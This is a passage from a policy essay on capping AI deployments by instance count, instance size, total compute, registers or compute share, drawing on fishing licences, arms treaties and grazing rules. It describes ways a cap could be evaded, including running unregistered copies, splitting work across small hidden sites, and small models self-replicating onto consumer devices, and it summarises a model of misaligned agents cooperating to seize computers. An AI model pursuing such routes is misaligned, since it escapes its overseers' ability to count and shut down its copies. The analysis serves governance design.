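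Within two years, owners had replaced 76 boats with 76 new ones. Their total capacity roughly tripled, from 186 to 596 tons of fish, and their total value rose about tenfold, from $174,000 to $1,773,000. These boats were only about 1.5% of the fleet, and owners probably replaced their smallest and oldest boats first, so the figures exaggerate the change in the fleet as a whole. They still show how much larger and more valuable owners would make their boats when the rules allowed it.

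The fishermen's union had warned that licensing boats instead of people would lead to overinvestment. In 1970 the government required each new boat to have no more tonnage than the one it replaced. Designers found ways around this too, and the government then limited length as well. Swenerton quotes the economist Rögnvaldur Hannesson, who compared these efforts to pressing a balloon and seeing it expand elsewhere. Fisheries economists call this "capital stuffing".

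Owners could also combine several licences into one. The government did not restrict types of gear until 1977, so the licences of a few small gillnetters, which catch fish in a hanging net, could become one licence for a seiner, which surrounds whole schools with a much larger net. This kept the tonnage the same but greatly increased the catch a boat could take. Similarly, consolidation under a compute cap keeps the chips the same but could produce a stronger system.

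To shrink the fleet, the government bought and removed 361 boats, about 7% of the total, for about $6 million before the programme stopped in 1974. New investment in the remaining boats was already many times that amount. The limit had made licences valuable, and by the end of 1973 they sold for $4,000 to $5,000 per ton of boat, more than the government could afford. Large salmon runs and high fish prices also contributed to the boom. But a regulator that sells or gives away tradable permits for AI instances could find them too expensive to buy back if it later needed to reduce their number.

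Bigger boats did not produce more salmon, since the stocks could yield only a limited catch. Each owner invested to take fish that another boat would otherwise have caught. The parallel with AI is close if the aim is to weaken selection among lineages, because a lineage that enlarges its instances also gains share at the expense of the others. The parallel is weaker for output, since extra chips do useful work.

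### What extra size costs

The growth was much larger for the salmon boats than for the cars, and the value of a permit may explain why. Suppose a unit has a fixed cost F whatever its size, each step of size costs p, and a unit of size s gives a benefit of s^b, where b is between 0 and 1. If a permit is worth P, the cost per unit of benefit is

(F + P + p × s) / s^b,

which is lowest when

s = b × (F + P) / ((1 − b) × p).

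Without a limit, the value of a permit, P, is zero. The limit therefore multiplies the best size of a unit by 1 + P/F, where F is the unit's fixed cost.

Every car needs a body, an engine and a trip across the Pacific, so its fixed cost is high. In 1984 the quota premium was about a fifth of the average 1980 price of a Japanese car, and quality was 21% higher than in 1980. The salmon boats that owners replaced were worth about $2,300 each and held about 2.4 tons. At 1973 prices, the licence for such a boat would have cost about $10,000 to $12,000, four or five times the value of the boat. That licence price comes from a boom after the replacements, and two cases aren't enough to confirm a formula, but size or quality grew more where permits were worth more relative to the car or boat.

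An AI instance has almost no fixed cost, since starting one takes little more than loading its instructions. If that fixed cost is $1 a day and a permit is worth $9 a day, the formula gives a tenfold increase in the best size. The formula assumes that instances work on separate jobs, that the price of chips doesn't change, and that nothing else, such as the smallest model able to do the job, already sets the size. Even so, a count cap would probably increase the size of AI instances by a larger factor than the export limit did for cars. If the cap is too loose to matter, permits are worth nothing and don't encourage larger instances, though a developer might still enlarge its instances for other reasons, as the United States did with its missiles.

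Chips are the main cost of enlarging an instance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or $31,250 each. At that price, enlarging the example lineage's instances tenfold would require about $2.8 billion of additional chips, and enlarging them a hundredfold about $31 billion. Navies and fishermen had to build new ships and boats, but a company that already owns the chips could move them from other work. It could then run more parallel drafts per instance within hours or days, and would need months only if it had to train a larger model.

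### Whether regulators can measure size

These rules often limited what could be seen. In 1972, satellites could photograph silos and submarines but could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The 1975 draft of SALT II came with a separate protocol on verifying MIRVs, and START I allowed inspectors to visit missile bases to count warheads.

Warships were easier to measure because displacement is a single number, though the drafters still had to define it. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the text of the 1930 treaty, excludes fuel, lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water from a submarine's displacement. No single measure captured a fishing boat's ability to catch fish, so limits on tonnage and length each left out part of it. For cars, Feenstra needed seven features and a statistical model, which would be hard to write into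 a trade agreement.

Computing power adds up across chips, which makes it a better measure than any of these except displacement and throw-weight. It is also easier to measure for a whole data centre than for one instance. A launcher is a separate object that an inspector can examine, but hundreds of instances can share one rack, and the inspector needs the operator's logs to see how much each one uses. To check a limit on the total, the inspector can start with the chips. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Their proposal would prohibit more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place outside monitored facilities.

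### How fast the measure goes out of date

A weight limit keeps most of its meaning for years if the amount a ton can do grows slowly. The quality of imported steel rose 7.4% over about five years. START I gave the two countries seven years to reach its final limits, and the rockets' lifting power meant the same thing at the end as at the start. If AI efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year, the middle of Tadepalli's range, it would rise about 610-fold over seven years. A compute cap on START I's timetable would therefore lose most of its effect before it fully applied.

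Scher and colleagues propose a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. They expect better algorithms to weaken the ban, so they would also restrict research on such algorithms. None of the four historical rules needed anything so strict. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

The speed of AI also leaves less time to correct a badly designed rule. Canada added its tonnage rule about a year after it began licensing boats, but did not restrict gear until 1977. The naval powers took eight years to limit the total tonnage of cruisers, and 19 years passed between the launcher freeze and the signing of START I. A developer with spare chips could make its instances ten times larger in far less time than even the fastest of these corrections took.

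## Combining limits on number, size and total

A regulator that will be slow to correct its rules has a reason to limit several quantities from the beginning, as START I did with missiles, warheads and throw-weight. For an AI lineage, the corresponding quantities are the number of instances, the size of each one and their total compute. A regulator could limit size and total together, combine number and size into one weighted count, supplement a limit on the total with a register of instances, or limit the lineage's share of all AI compute.

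### A budget with a maximum size

The simplest combination adds a limit on each instance to the lineage's compute budget. The total must stay within C_max, as under a compute cap, and every instance i must also satisfy

cᵢ ≤ s_max,

where cᵢ is its compute and s_max is the largest size allowed.

A lineage that uses its whole budget must then run at least C_max / s_max instances. With a budget of 10,000 H100-equivalents and a size limit of 10, the example lineage would need at least 1,000 instances. It could still consolidate, but its largest instance would grow tenfold instead of 10,000-fold.

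The limit is less effective if the instances cooperate, because 1,000 instances that share their results may act as one system using the whole budget. A regulator could instead apply the limit to systems, using Aguirre's test of whether instances influence each other's work, but that would rule out some valuable teamwork. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's theorem in 28.7 hours would count as one system, and if each used one H100-equivalent, the system would use 100 times the limit. A team of ten would comply but take about 120 days if the work divided evenly, or less because a smaller team would lose less time to coordination.

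Chip design could enforce a maximum size. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose building limits on computation into chips and restricting how many chips can link together, to make very large training runs physically impossible. They compare these limits to employers withholding tax from wages, since both take effect before anyone can break the rule. They acknowledge that the hardware isn't ready.

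This tool is too imprecise to enforce the size limit on inference. If the chips' design allows the 72-chip rack described earlier, it also allows one instance to use the whole rack, which is 18 times the size limit. The regulator would need operators' logs to enforce any limit smaller than a rack.

### Counting by size

Grazing rules face a similar problem, because a sheep eats less than a cow. US federal regulations (eCFR) measure grazing in "animal unit months". One unit is the forage that a cow, or its equivalent in other animals, needs for a month. Lane writes in *How many sheep does it take to make a cow* that reference books and government agencies routinely treat five ewes as one cow. At that rate, an allowance of 100 animal unit months would feed 100 cows or 500 ewes for a month.

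The same method for AI would give each instance a weight w that depends on its size, and limit the sum of the weights:

w(c₁) + w(c₂) + … + w(c_N) ≤ W.

One simple choice is w(c) = (c / c₀)^θ, where c₀ is a reference size, such as one H100-equivalent, and θ sets how fast the weight rises with size. The rule is a count cap if θ is 0, because every instance then counts as one, and a compute cap if θ is 1. The table shows the results for different values of θ if W is 10,000 and the example lineage makes each instance 100 times larger.

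| θ | Weight of each larger instance | Instances allowed | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

With an exponent of 0.5, part of the growth loophole remains, since the lineage can use ten times its original compute. With an exponent of 1.5, the lineage can gain compute by shrinking its instances. An instance a tenth of the reference size has a weight of only about 0.03, so the lineage could run about 316,000 of them and use about 31,600 H100-equivalents.

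The exponent also affects whether developers consolidate. In the earlier model, n instances of size s produce work worth n^a × s^b. A weighted count fixes n × s^θ, so the value changes with size as s^(b − aθ), and the developer gains nothing from changing size when θ = b / a. That is 0.71 if a is 0.7 and b is 0.5, and 1.4 if a is 0.5 and b is 0.7. A regulator could discourage consolidation by setting θ above b / a, but that ratio differs from task to task.

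A better weight is the larger of 1 and c / c₀. Every instance then counts as at least one unit, and instances above the reference size count in proportion to their compute. With W at 10,000, the lineage cannot have more than 10,000 instances or use more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. This rule is slightly stricter than two separate caps. A lineage with 5,000 instances of size 0.5 and 5,000 of size 1.5 would exactly meet both caps, but its weighted count would be 12,500.

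The choice of weights is open to dispute. Lane notes that ranching has no universal definition of an animal unit and that the five-to-one rate is an old convention. A bulletin from the University of Wyoming Extension sets an animal unit month at 750 pounds of dry forage and advises ranchers to check that everyone involved agrees on the definition.

AI researchers already use weighted budgets in experiments. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave each AI agent a budget of 5 million tokens. An output token counted as two input tokens, and a cached input token, which the server had already processed, counted as a tenth of one. Under these weights, a coding agent that sends 25,000 cached tokens and 2,000 new ones and receives 300 in reply uses 5,100 tokens of its budget for a request of 27,300 tokens. The agents could also call the model they ran on, but those calls counted against the same budget,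 so an agent couldn't get extra compute by passing work to copies of itself.

A limit on total operations also needs a rule for number formats. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its total by switching formats.

### A budget with a register

The regulator could also require every running instance to be on a register R, on top of the compute cap. Each entry would give the instance's model, operator, creator and allotted compute. If M is the total compute that auditors measure on the chips, and rᵢ is the compute allotted to entry i, the unexplained compute is

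M − (sum of rᵢ over all entries in R).

If the example lineage has 10,000 entries of one H100-equivalent each and the chips show 10,300 H100-equivalents in use, the auditors have to account for the extra 300. The excess could come from unregistered copies or from registered ones that use more than their allotment.

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, the registry scheme discussed earlier, gives agents reasons to register the copies they make. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the software that checks a registered agent's acts will not relay transactions for an unregistered copy. If an agent makes unexpected copies, the software can restrict what the agent may do even before it breaks a specific rule. The law could also require registered agents to report any unregistered agents they meet.

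A register is harder to maintain when instances are shorter-lived. If each instance in the example lineage lasts one minute, the register needs about 167 new entries every second. Recording one entry per run would reduce the burden but hide many agents. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a workflow in Anthropic's coding tool can start up to 1,000 agents, with 16 working at once by default and up to 256 if the user changes a setting. With one entry per workflow, 10,000 entries could represent 160,000 working agents at the default setting, or 2.56 million at the maximum.

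The number of agents may matter even when their total compute is fixed. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of misaligned agents that cooperate to gain access to computers and run more agents on them. They compare the rate at which the population adds members with the rate at which it loses them to shutdowns and expired access. If the agents work separately, the size of the population has no effect on whether it grows. If they work together, the chance of a successful attempt rises with the number N:

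p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N / N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the chance for a tested group of N₀ agents and β measures how much cooperation helps. The population grows once p(N) is above a critical level.

In one illustration, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, the population needs 20% to outgrow its losses, and β is 0.035. The population shrinks if it has fewer than about 463 agents and grows if it has more. With the same formula, if better agents raised the success rate of the group of 16 to 15%, the critical number would fall to about 90, so a safe cap on numbers would also need regular updating.

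Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't estimate whether any real population is near such a threshold. They note that OpenAI's published data on cybersecurity tasks covers teams of at most 16 agents, although the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. They also count a controller and its internal sub-agents as one unit, so their N could be much smaller than the number of instances on a register.

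Their main model gives only weak support for a separate limit on the number of agents. It assumes that every agent has the same resources and that the group's useful work is proportional to N, so doubling the agents has the same effect as doubling the compute. A compute cap could then keep a population below the threshold just as well as a count cap.

The number of copies would matter more if agents could build on each other's discoveries, which Crawley and Tanaka say could make useful work grow with the square of N. If work also grew in proportion to instance size, 10,000 small instances would do 100 times as much work as 100 larger instances with the same total budget. In the team experiments described earlier, however, adding agents to a single task usually brought much less than a proportional gain.

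### A cap on a lineage's share

A share cap limits a lineage to a fraction φ of all AI compute:

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N ≤ φ × C_all.

Limiting each lineage's share is the most direct way to weaken selection between lineages, because that share is what selection would increase. It also needs less updating than a fixed budget, because when every lineage's algorithms improve equally, no lineage gains on the others.

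However, an allowance set as a share of capacity grows with the supply of chips. If capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year that Li measured, a 1% share grows from 10,000 H100-equivalents to about 67,600 in two years. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not their share of the total. The danger from a single strong system also depends on the absolute number of chips it uses, so a share cap does little to limit peak capability.

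A share cap can also become impossible to meet. Suppose 100 lineages each use 10,000 H100-equivalents under a 1% cap, and one of them shuts down. The total falls to 990,000, so the other 99 must each cut their use to 9,900. Those cuts lower the total and therefore the limit, so the lineages must keep cutting until none is running. A 1% cap can be met only if there are at least 100 lineages. A regulator could avoid this by measuring shares against all installed chips, including idle ones, or by choosing a looser cap such as 10%, which needs only ten lineages.

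### How the example lineage fares

In the table, the example lineage starts with 10,000 instances of one H100-equivalent each. The count cap is 10,000 instances, the compute cap is 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size limit is 10 H100-equivalents per instance, and the training limit keeps training compute at its current level. The training row gives the annual growth in the length of tasks that models complete half the time.

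| What the lineage does | Count cap | Compute cap | Budget plus size limit | Budget plus size limit plus training limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes ten times as many copies of the same size | Stopped: 10,000 instances | Stopped: 10,000 instances | Stopped: 10,000 instances | Stopped: 10,000 instances |
| Makes ten times as many, each a tenth the size | Stopped: 10,000 instances | Untouched: 100,000 instances | Untouched: 100,000 instances | Untouched: 100,000 instances |
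| Makes every instance 100 times larger | Untouched: 1,000,000 H100-equivalents | Stopped: 10,000 H100-equivalents | Stopped: 10,000 H100-equivalents | Stopped: 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Consolidates into the largest instances allowed | Untouched: one of size 10,000 | Untouched: one of size 10,000 | Slowed: 1,000 of size 10 | Slowed: 1,000 of size 10 |
| Trains better models | Untouched: sevenfold | Untouched: sevenfold | Untouched: sevenfold | Slowed: 2.4-fold |
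| Runs 1,000 H100-equivalents off the register | Untouched: 11,000 in use | Untouched: 11,000 in use | Untouched: 11,000 in use | Untouched: 11,000 in use |

Only the count cap stops the lineage from splitting into many smaller instances that could overwhelm its supervisors. The other designs would also prevent this if they counted each instance as at least one unit, because 100,000 small instances would then total ten times the limit.

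The training figures come from Tadepalli's estimates. Even with a training limit, the inference budget loses force each year as algorithms become more efficient.

### Undeclared hardware

All these formulas add up only recorded instances or chips. If a lineage uses 10,000 recorded H100-equivalents and U unrecorded ones, an auditor sees 10,000 regardless of U. Enforcing a cap also requires someone who can carry out an order to stop, and a copy running on stolen or secret hardware may have no known operator.

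Scher and colleagues chose their limit of 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents per site partly because it makes large training runs impractical. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which their agreement requires monitoring, and about two years to reach 10^24, the level it forbids. Very few individuals own that many chips, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites below 100 to be difficult to find.

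The whole example lineage is therefore about the size of the smallest site that is still fairly easy to find. A secret site a tenth of that size might escape notice and, at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, could reach 10^24 training operations in about 12 days.

The 16-chip threshold suits training better than inference, because a large training run needs many linked chips, while instances with separate tasks can run anywhere. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, more than twice what the trillion-weight model Kimi K2.6 needs. A developer could spread the example lineage over 625 sites with 16 H100s each, for about $313 million in chips. The draft agreement forbids splitting up chips to avoid monitoring, but inspectors would have to find the sites to prove a violation. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement mainly to prevent the training of dangerous models, and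 they say controlling inference would require more invasive measures.

Small models may not need data-centre chips. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a report from Anthropic, conclude that small models may be only months away from being able to replicate on cheap consumer devices. Such copies might spread slowly, but nobody could shut them all down from one place. This conclusion rests partly on the eight-machine test described earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports a complaint that the test's conditions were too easy. She also notes that the largest models have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down.

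Caps work best on large models whose weights are secret. A registry can't stop hidden copies of small open-weight models from running. Tight caps may also encourage hidden copies, because an operator that can't get another permit has more to gain from running a copy without one.

### The cost to useful work

A cap on inference prevents uses of AI that may be entirely harmless. AI Futures Project treats service to outside customers as the safer use of chips. Besides the 70% minimum for such service described earlier, it suggests that companies use at least 25% of their compute for safety research that they publish. For a company with OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, 70% would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, around 120 times the example lineage's budget. A company could meet both the 70% minimum and a lineage cap only if it had many lineages or a much larger budget for each.

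A lineage cap doesn't limit how much AI the world uses. Customers one lineage can't serve can turn to another, and a company with idle chips can rent them out. The main loss is that some people have to use a model that suits them less well.

If operators drop their least valuable work first, the loss is also proportionally smaller than the cut in compute. If companies can trade permits, the price shows roughly how much the cap costs at the margin. Canada bought back salmon licences, and a regulator could avoid having to do the same by making permits expire.

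### The power to set the cap

Whoever sets the caps can decide which AI companies grow, and a government could use that power to reward its allies. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence concentrates power much more, since perhaps one to ten people would control the winning system. Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI 2040* that a tiny group could effectively control the world. This argument supports an agreement that prevents superintelligence better than it supports a lineage cap, which might not prevent it. Supporters of a cap meant only to keep lineages in balance would have to justify the regulator's powers by smaller benefits.

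The rules for changing a cap can limit abuse. In the draft agreement, the head of the technical body can change thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless an executive council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can block a decision. This protects the two countries from each other but gives everyone else little protection.

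A published formula is also harder to abuse than an official's judgment. AI Futures Project thinks limits based on expert risk assessments are the best option in principle, but accepts that they are more vulnerable to government malice or incompetence because they are subjective. A compute cap leaves less room for favouritism, although a regulator could still quietly help a company by underrating the computing power of the type of chip it uses.

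A register gives the regulator more power than a budget does, because the register shows who runs each instance and which agent created it. An auditor checking a budget only needs to see the model and chip-hours for each job.

### Rivals without a cap

If only one lineage accepts a cap, its share of compute shrinks as the others grow. Suppose two lineages each start with 10,000 H100-equivalents, and one is capped at that level while the other grows 2.6-fold a year. After two years, the capped lineage's share of their combined compute has fallen from 50% to 13%. If companies that worry about safety are more willing to accept caps, a voluntary cap would favour the lineages of companies that worry less.

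Tom's Hardware (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* that Anthropic would slow or pause development only if its closest rivals verifiably did the same, because stopping alone would only change who leads. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, a company in another country might catch up in a couple of years.

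AI Futures Project sees some international benefit in the United States acting alone, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This is a reason for a country to limit training unilaterally, but not to cap inference, since companies under an inference cap could still train stronger models that rivals could learn from.

A share cap is easier to adopt before rivals agree, because the allowance grows as their compute does. In the example of two lineages, if only the first adopted a 50% cap, it could match the second's growth but not get ahead, while the second could still pull ahead. A company that hoped to lead would therefore still want its rivals to accept the cap first.
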